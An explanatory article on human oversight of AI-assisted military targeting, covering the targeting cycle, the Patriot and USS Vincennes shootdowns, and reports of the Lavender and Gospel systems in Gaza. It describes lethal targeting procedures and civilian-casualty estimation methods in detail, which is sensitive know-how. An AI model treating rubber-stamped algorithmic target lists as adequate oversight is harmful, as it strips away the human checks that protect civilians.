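# Human oversight and trust in AI-directed military command: what soldiers can know about decisions made by algorithms

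## How an order reaches a soldier, and where AI enters

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images and intercepted signals for targets, to rank what they find, to draft plans and, in a few weapons, to choose what to hit. Human oversight of military AI means the ways people examine, approve, correct or stop what this software does. Most public discussion of oversight concerns the commander who approves a strike. Many more people serve below that commander as rank-and-file personnel, the enlisted members and junior officers who carry out orders but do not set targets or policy. They load, aim and launch weapons and fly aircraft, and their orders often contain little more than a place and a time.

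Retired General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, said in 2026 that his command had built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it in that year's war with Iran. Lyngaas's CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports the remark, along with accounts from several sources that AI tools had flagged potential targets for commanders in that war.

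### The chain of command and the targeting cycle

Orders travel down a chain of command, which runs from a head of government or defence minister through senior commanders to the crew of a single launcher. Each person obeys the one above and answers for those below. Military law punishes soldiers who disobey a lawful order, though they may have to refuse one that is plainly illegal. In practice, nearly everyone starts by assuming an order is lawful, because a unit could not fight if each member waited for proof.

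Orders to attack come out of a targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target to assessing the result of the attack. Soldiers also call it the kill chain. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's manual on joint targeting, divides the cycle into six phases. The commander states objectives and sets limits. Intelligence staff study the enemy, propose targets and rank them by priority. Specialists work out which weapon would have the desired effect and what harm it might do to nearby civilians. The commander then approves, changes or rejects the list, and the staff assign targets to units. The units plan and carry out their missions. Finally, analysts assess the damage, which may start the process again. The phases can overlap.

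For targets that appear during operations, the department uses a shorter sequence inside the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The "fix" step includes positive identification, or establishing what the object is from its observed characteristics. NATO (2016) records a comment from Italy that places identification at the same step of a nearly identical sequence. Staff may know less about such a target before the attack than about one they prepared in advance. When a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the approval process can be much shorter.

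### What the software does, and where the person stands

Software can do four different jobs in this sequence, and a soldier's position depends a good deal on which one it is doing.

AI can supply information, as radar did for the crew of an F-4 Phantom in the 1980s. The radar showed that other aircraft were near, and the crew decided what to do about them. Jack Shanahan, who flew the jet and later became the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, gave this example in *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). The article also includes a newer example, a rifle sight whose maker advertises that it can detect people at more than 600 yards.

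AI can act as a decision-support system, which analyses data and proposes a target or a plan that a person can accept or reject. One example is the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that moves detected objects into a queue for US commanders to consider.

AI can assign tasks. Ukraine's GIS Arta pairs each known Russian target with the artillery unit that its algorithm ranks as best placed to fire. The time between detection and fire fell from 20 minutes to one, according to a report in *The Times* cited by MIT Technology Review. Gregory Allen, an architect of the Pentagon's AI policies, called GIS Arta "just traditional software", so even fairly simple programs can change how a gun crew gets its work. The pairing is still a recommendation if an officer reviews it, but the software has assigned the task if the crew receives the pairing as an instruction.

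And it can attack. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Military writers describe humans as in, on or off the loop, terms Simpson defines in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*. Humans are in the loop when the system needs their explicit authorisation before it engages a target. They are on the loop when they monitor the system and can step in to stop or change what it does. They are off the loop, or out of it, when the system identifies and engages targets without them. These terms usually describe the role of one person, the approver, and don't specify how much that person knows. Someone at headquarters can be "in the loop" by giving approval while the crew who fire have seen nothing.

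All of these arrangements exist in 2026. American officials say that people make the decisions in their military, with help from machines. Lyngaas reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "AI is not making lethal decisions." Automated air defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, within narrow limits that people set beforehand, while operators watch.

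Many Ukrainian drones fall between the categories. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, described them to Business Insider, and the news agency UNIAN summarised his account in *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The operator marks a target for the drone's camera, and if Russian jamming then cuts the link, the drone finishes the attack alone. A person is in the loop when the target is chosen, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. Zhluktenko added that the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in control. Jamming gives armies a reason to change that, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will push human targeting aside completely.

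Russia may already have gone further. On 6 July 2026 a drone exploded near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* both relay a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian commanders and the specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had chosen the filling station and that the drone's software had then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. The stronger evidence for this is an unencrypted computer module, from which the Ukrainians read stored terrain images and code for recognising particular objects. The drone also had no control antennas, but that would not prove that software picked the target, since a drone can also fly a programmed route. These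 findings come from one side in the war, and Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, qualified them with "if confirmed".

### One target, from image to launcher

In a fictional example, a drone photographs a farmyard near a front line on Monday morning. The image shows two long vehicles under netting and is tagged with a time and a position. It does not show who owns the vehicles or what the yard looked like on Sunday.

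A detection program draws a box round the vehicles and labels them "rocket launcher, 0.87". The score reflects how well the image fits what the program learned in training. It means an 87 per cent chance of being right only if someone has tested the program on similar yards in similar light and found that about 87 per cent of labels with that score were correct. The analyst's screen shows the box, the label and the score, but not the program's second choice, "grain trailer".

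The analyst agrees with the label, finds nine-day-old radio intercepts from the area, and nominates the site. In the American procedure, a potential target gets an electronic folder for intelligence, planning data and legal information. The folder for this farm is the fullest record anyone will ever have, and the analyst notes there that the netting might be agricultural and that another drone pass would help. In the nomination's field for the type of target, the analyst enters "rocket launcher" without the score.

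A validation board checks the nomination against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The staff also consult the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals and schools. Intelligence agencies can vet a target as well, but the US Department of Defense makes vetting optional and intends it for targets that the commander thinks are easy to misidentify or may also have a civilian use. The commander doesn't think either is true of a rocket launcher in a field, so this target isn't vetted. The farm is added to a target list with a number, a name, a location and a rank. Staff then condense the folder into a brief for the planners, leaving out the remark about the netting and the dates of the intercepts.

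On Wednesday the commander approves the list, with the farm in 41st place. A rocket battery receives a tasking order that names the target, the weapon and the time, but not the alternatives, such as waiting for the second drone pass. On Thursday the launcher crew receive an aimpoint, a three-dimensional coordinate that a certified analyst has carefully measured. It gives the location precisely but does not show what is there now, and the photograph behind it is three days old.

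Nobody in this story acted in bad faith, and American doctrine discourages this loss of information. The department writes that unit planners do much better work when they get the reasoning behind their tasks, and it wants them to have direct access to the details of each target. It also wants someone to keep checking, during execution, that planned targets are accurately located. But a crew with minutes to fire would not have time to read the folder even if they had it, and a bare "0.87" would mean little to them without the program's test record. Some condensing is unavoidable, but doubts are removed before other information.

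### Authenticity, lawfulness, factual basis

A person who receives an order might check its authenticity (whether it comes from someone with the authority to give it), its lawfulness and its factual basis. The launcher crew can check authenticity well, through codes, secure channels and known voices. They can judge lawfulness only from the order itself. An order to shell a hospital would alarm them, but an order to strike a rocket launcher at a given coordinate looks lawful whatever is in the yard, because its lawfulness depends on facts they cannot see.

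Major Harold Hering faced this problem in 1973, though no AI was involved. He had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War and was training in California to launch nuclear missiles. After class, he privately asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, as Bunk words it in *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*. The instructor asked him to put the question in writing.

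Two officers each decoded the order, compared results and had to turn their keys at the same moment. Hering explained in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that he had no complaint about these checks on the crew, but was bothered by the "complete void or blackout" at the level where the order began. He wrote in his letter that he would turn his key, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be placing blind faith in one man's judgment.

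A valid launch code could give him evidence that the order was authentic, but it could not establish that the law permitted the launch, that the president was in his right mind, or that the attack the president believed he was answering was real. Even the evidence of authenticity was flawed. Bruce Blair, a missile officer of the same period, later disclosed that he had worked out how to launch his missiles without authorisation, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

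The Air Force told Hering that he had no need to know. By his account, it pulled him out of training about six days before graduation, withheld his promotion and took away his security clearance. He said it ordered him to retire once he had exhausted his appeals. The general in charge of Strategic Air Command remembered the case differently. He wrote that Hering had attached a condition to every promise to turn the key, such as being convinced that the launch was a moral necessity. Hering told Radiolab that this was false.

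A serious argument for the severity is that deterrence works only if the enemy believes the crews will fire, and a crew that weighs each order for itself weakens that belief. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, made this case on the same programme and admitted that it leaves a dilemma. But by his own account, Hering wanted to hear that somebody better placed had the power to check the order, not to judge it himself. Nobody had that power. William Perry, defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, said on the programme that no one has the right to countermand a president's decision to launch.

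### What AI changes

Even before AI, soldiers could seldom check the facts behind a distant order. Gunners have long fired at map references from observers they could not see, and bomber crews flew to targets that other people had chosen from photographs. Such crews depend on checks made further up the chain of command, and those are the checks AI can alter.

A commentator in War on the Rocks argued in 2026 that earlier technology mostly made weapons faster or more accurate after a person had decided what to hit, whereas targeting software makes that decision itself. That seems too strong for a decision-support system, since the commander can still say no. The article is more convincing when it argues that software that filters options determines which ones a commander sees. In the fictional farmyard, no one at headquarters rejected the grain trailer, because that option never reached them.

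The pace of strikes also affects human review. The article divides a day by a thousand strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. This average treats the decisions as a single queue. Ten teams working in parallel would have over 14 minutes per decision, and staff may have prepared many of the targets beforehand. Even so, a review process designed for dozens of targets a day will not work the same way on a thousand.

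When a US strike in Kabul in 2021 turned out to be a mistake, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If software nominates a target in a way that no one can retrace, reviewers can't learn from a mistake in the same way. Bad data misleads human analysts too, as Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel in the office of the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out to Lyngaas, so intelligence was not always reliable before AI.

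The result then depends heavily on how the reviewer treats the output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst who has seen forty correct boxes in a row barely glances at the forty-first. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. An officer who switches the program off after one embarrassing error may be showing this aversion. Sternly warning reviewers about automation bias can produce algorithm aversion.

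Simpson uses a Go match to illustrate how hard it can be to tell good judgment from either of them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it calculated a human would make one time in 10,000. The move baffled expert commentators, and one called it simply bad, but AlphaGo won the game. Simpson expects software for military headquarters to produce similar recommendations, which look wasteful or dangerous but may be brilliant. A commander who trusts her own instinct instead can defend the choice by accepted military standards, but she may have thrown away a decisive advantage. The Go commentators could see the result within hours, but the commander has to choose before she knows the outcome, and the crew who fire on her order will not know that she had a choice to make.

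## Patriot crews in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Air defence crews have more information than a launcher crew given only a coordinate, because their consoles show radar data about the target, but they can still misidentify it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet because they believed their software's false reports of incoming missiles. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. They believed one another's mistaken judgement that it was a fighter, although their radar system had tracked it correctly throughout.

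Both systems followed rules that engineers had programmed, and neither learned from data as current image-recognition software does. But their crews had to decide within minutes or seconds whether to act on the information they had, a task that operators of newer systems would recognise.

### How a Patriot battery classified a track

Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. When its radar detects an object, its computer follows the object as a "track" and compares the way it flies with stored criteria for each type of threat. The system also sends a radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. If the track fits the criteria for one type of threat and no answer comes back, the operators see the symbol for that threat on their screen.

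In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that Patriot does not fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in cluttered airspace where objects are far easier to confuse. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

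Crews used the Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through each step of the engagement. Hawley thinks the army was far too pleased with the system after the war. The army then gave operators less training and staffed the consoles with less experienced crews.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

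The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The software had matched the Tornado to very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available around the world, and the jet's descent towards its own base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The IFF query failed because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know that their aircraft was not responding.

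The battery could also have queried the Tornado with the simpler, unencrypted codes that every coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them. This might not have saved the aircraft, since a power failure may have stopped it from replying to that query too. The board still listed the missing codes as one of eight contributory factors.

Another factor was that the battery was operating "autonomously". The board meant that the crew were working largely cut off from headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

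The crew's best remaining check was to wait. The board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But waiting is frightening for people who believe a missile is heading for their radar, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on false alarms. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame.

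### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which in effect put a person back in the loop.

In April 2003, radar interference produced a track that the Patriot software reported as a ballistic missile, though no missile existed. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the reported missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot was killed.

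The order was authentic, and the people who carried it out had no reason to think it unlawful. But the director seems either not to have known that the batteries were in automatic mode or to have forgotten it under pressure. He could have found out by asking if he had realized that the setting mattered.

An army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence to call off the interceptor in flight and had not done so. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, since the crews in both accidents had done what the army had trained them to do. He also doubted that the launch crew knew for certain at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

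### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

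This ratio makes even a very reliable classifier dangerous. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms over the war, compared with nine real ones, and a missile symbol would be about as likely to mark a friendly aircraft as a missile. The real error rate was evidently lower, but operators needed to understand that an alarm from a good system could still be false.

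The board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen in this war. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

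### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the Vincennes already had a good deal of control. Their Aegis system combined a powerful radar with computers and shared displays, and it tracked many objects at once, but the crew had to identify the types of aircraft themselves. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments by senior reviewers General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

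On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late, four minutes after the ship opened fire on the gunboats. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire on it about seven minutes later. The ship fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

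The first mistake was about the airliner's identity. The airliner was transmitting the code assigned by the control tower, and Aegis recorded no other. But an operator using a separate IFF read-out briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That read-out covered a fixed area until someone moved it by hand, and the operator had set it on Bandar Abbas. Crist thought it plausible that the signal came from a military aircraft on the ground and that weather conditions carried it unusually far.

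The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on a large shared screen. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who tracked air contacts, queried the aircraft again and received only the ordinary code, but he stayed convinced that it was an F-14. Another officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

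The second mistake concerned altitude. In the last half-minute or so before the decision, the coordinator was reporting that the aircraft was descending, which made it look more like an attacker. Aegis recorded a steady climb from take-off until the missiles struck. Some crew members remembered the figures correctly, but others' recollections differed widely from the data.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis data | Altitude one crew member remembered |
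|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Around launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |

The remembered altitudes were too high early on and too low later, so together they suggest a descent. Some of these memories may have formed after the event. An altitude of 7,800 feet appears in the recorded data only after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling. The crew may also have been confused by a track number that the airliner had briefly carried and that a British ship then gave to a distant friendly jet. One Vincennes operator called up that number for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Two of his colleagues remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, when its real speed was about 380, though the similarity to the jet's speed could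 be a coincidence.

The crew had the correct altitude and gave it in their radio warnings to the aircraft as 7,000 feet at 30 miles and 10,000 feet at 20 miles. The airliner did not reply.

### Why the data lost

Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the recordings. Their report suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who firmly expect something reject information that does not fit and perceive what would complete the scenario they expect.

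The crew of the Vincennes had good reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Ships had standing guidance to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew treated the airliner as a possible threat from the start. The ship had never been in combat before that day. During the engagement one of its guns jammed, and it turned so sharply to bring the other to bear that books and equipment fell off the desks.

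The display also made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared among many other numbers on each operator's smaller read-out, and no one could tell from a single glance whether it was rising. Rogers concentrated on the gunboats and relied on a senior officer beside him to follow the situation in the air.

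This officer had the read-out in front of him but did not check it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He knew the petty officers who were reporting and considered them reliable. A second officer might have caught the error, but he was inexperienced and struggling with his console, which kept prompting him to select a weapon when he pressed the button to engage.

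The crew had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. That was enough time to read the altitude twice and see that it had gone up. Nobody could have contacted the airline or sent another aircraft to look. One operator did check the commercial timetable, but it was little help because the flight was late.

The two reviewers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any single fact would have decided the outcome, because an aircraft at the correct altitude could still have attacked, and this one was still closing on the ship without answering. But Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles, the range at which he had said he would engage, because he had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He was evidently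 willing to wait when evidence was missing, which gives Crist's view some support.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had been tracking the same aircraft. Its captain noted that it was at 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. His job was easier, since he was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards him. Two of his crew had recognised it as a civilian flight and said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

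Crowe concluded that the shootdown did not result from culpable conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named Commander Lustig as the officer faulted for passing on unverified information. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one person, which the defence secretary ordered withdrawn.

### A human was present each time

All three shootdowns happened despite having a human in the loop, the safeguard people often conclude armies need after accidents with automated weapons. A crew decided to fire at the Tornado, an officer gave the order that released the missile at the F/A-18, and Rogers turned the firing key himself.

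These are all cases in which people failed, so we can't tell from them how often operators stopped a bad engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war, and there may have been many occasions when somebody looked at a symbol, had doubts and waited. The Defense Science Board had good reason to want more human control, but more control helps only if operators have the information, time and skill to use it.

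The same advice would not have helped both crews. The Patriot operators showed automation bias, and a warning to trust the software less might have saved the Tornado. On the Vincennes, that warning would have been useless or harmful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which includes an experiment on automation bias, treats the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. The label fits only loosely, because Aegis made no identification that the crew could reject. Much of the trouble was that people under pressure relied on what their colleagues said instead of checking the displayed data.

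Better design might have made them look. Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and redesigning the displays so that the captain could separate vital information from the rest. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. These changes would have given the people already in the loop a quick way to catch the error, without adding anyone to it.

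### Staying alert in front of a machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to Hawley's investigation of the Patriot losses.

Hawley's answer was discouraging. A person who operates a system by hand keeps practising and always has a rough idea of what is going on, while a person who supervises an automated system mostly watches it work. Attention fades when nothing unusual happens, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless. A more reliable system may therefore leave its operator less prepared for a failure. When one occurs, the supervisor first has to work out what the system has been doing, and may have lost the skill to take over.

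He had warned the army about this in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 losses, a specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything" that happened to Patriot.

Training can help, but Hawley thinks an extra lesson on the dangers of trusting software is not enough. Patriot crews had learned set drills, and the army treated a correctly performed drill as proof of readiness. He wanted them to practise on hard and ambiguous cases until they understood how the software classified tracks and knew when to doubt it. Without that knowledge, he argues, a crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

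Hawley's argument also implies that training has limits, because he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He was no longer sure what adequate training for that job would look like. He still supports a high degree of automation against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot.

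### What changed in Patriot procedures

The US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, first responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by barring crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley considers that this effectively took Patriot out of the war. By then there were no more Iraqi ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the policy was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

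The army later accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley regards as perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors began teaching operators to question the system about a track and look for evidence that would confirm or contradict its classification.

He did not think this had solved the problem. By 2017 courses were not much longer, and the army still moved people out of the operator's seat before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script and they met a situation they had never seen in training.

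## Lavender in Gaza: approving a list made by software

One of the Israeli intelligence officers who vetted names for air strikes on Gaza in late 2023 says he spent about 20 seconds on each name. That is less time than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado, even though the officers had no missile coming towards them and did not have to decide within a minute.

The names came from Lavender, software that scores people. A companion system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures. Both are decision-support systems, because a person has to accept a proposal before anyone attacks. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and soldiers who used the systems disagree about how much that acceptance involved. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that outsiders can't fully judge which account is right unless the military opens its systems.

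### What the two systems produce

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reports that hundreds of algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks, and that Gospel turns the results into coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

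Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts once found 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was comparing rates of target production, not of air strikes.

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, first made the program public. Engineers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score. So could changing phones or addresses often, and people fleeing bombardment do both.

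In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with computer scientist Rainer Rehak and international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, Rehak says the program learns from a few confirmed militants and many people whose status nobody has established. On that description, a score of 80 means that someone closely resembles the confirmed militants. Like the "0.87" in the farmyard example, it does not necessarily mean an 80 per cent chance that the identification is right.

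A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that the scientists had loosely counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives and included them in the training data. A program trained on such examples will mark more people like them as operatives.

### From a score to a strike

According to these sources, in earlier wars the Israeli military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. For each commander, an officer cross-checked the evidence of his rank, found his address and established when he was there. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people, the military decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever his rank. Officers could not investigate tens of thousands of people in the old way, so they turned to Lavender.

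Lavender scored and ranked people, and the military set a threshold above which a person became a potential target. An officer checked the name. Other software linked the target to a family home, and a tracking program known as "Where's Daddy?" alerted a targeting officer when the target seemed to have entered it. Staff then chose a bomb, and three of the sources said they chose unguided ones for targets who were junior members. Staff compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a permitted maximum, and the air force attacked.

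Much of the targeting depended on treating a phone's location as its owner's. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) relays a soldier's account from *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor. The soldier recalled a strike on an apartment after the target had gone out and left his phone behind. The target's two young daughters were at home, and the soldier said both died.

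Soldiers also used phones to estimate how many people were in a building. One soldier told the Washington Post that his unit assessed about 50 buildings by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower and dividing by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. If 4,000 people normally lived in a district and 900 phones were connected to the tower, the program would report 22.5 per cent and show green. But if each phone's owner had one child without a phone, 1,800 people would be there, or 45 per cent. The soldier thought that calling residents to ask whether they were home would have been slower but more accurate.

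### The testimony and the denial

The best-known claims about Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine. They had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. Four said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90 per cent of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

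The figure of 20 seconds comes from a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. He said he used the time to confirm that the target was male, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He felt he had "zero added value as a human".

The IDF rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the tool the journalists had asked about as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. According to the IDF, information systems only help analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in IDF directives.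 The IDF also said that members of organised armed groups and people who directly participate in hostilities are lawful targets, and that its policy on this had not changed during the war.

The Israeli military also said that its procedures require it to assess military advantage and civilian harm for each target rather than by category. It said that it does not strike if it expects excessive harm, which commanders judge by what they know beforehand rather than by the outcome, and that it considers nearby civilians and structures when choosing munitions. It said that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that its aircraft calculate a precise release point for them, and that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and fighting from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. It said that it directs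 strikes only at military targets, tries to reduce harm to civilians and investigates exceptional incidents. It denied outright any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The claim that no such predictive system exists is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by a military officer at Tel Aviv University. The officer, who headed an intelligence unit's AI centre, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

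Most of the rest of the statement concerns what directives require, while the witnesses described what officers did. Several witnesses said that the army had authorised them to skip the examination, which contradicts the statement and cannot be explained by officers merely breaking the rules.

The testimony of six anonymous people is weak evidence for claims about a whole army, and they do not agree on everything. The magazine dates the automatic use of Lavender's lists from about two weeks into the war, yet an officer it calls E. said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only the first week or two. It supports their credibility that the witnesses were describing their own part in the killing, and that some defended the method. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

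### Later accounts

More than a dozen people familiar with the systems spoke to the Washington Post, and three of them independently described Lavender's scores. The newspaper reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's targeting centre around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours.

These times are far longer than 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, who studied automation bias among American cadets, cite the Post's article in a footnote to argue that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted.

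The second point is well supported, but the Post's article is weaker evidence for the first. It also reports that the military began requiring only one piece of human-derived intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. Another source said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male, as B. had described. Practice probably varied between units and weeks, so the 20-second figure is probably accurate for some reviewers but not for all. The two explanations are compatible, since a commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate also gives reviewers a reason to hurry.

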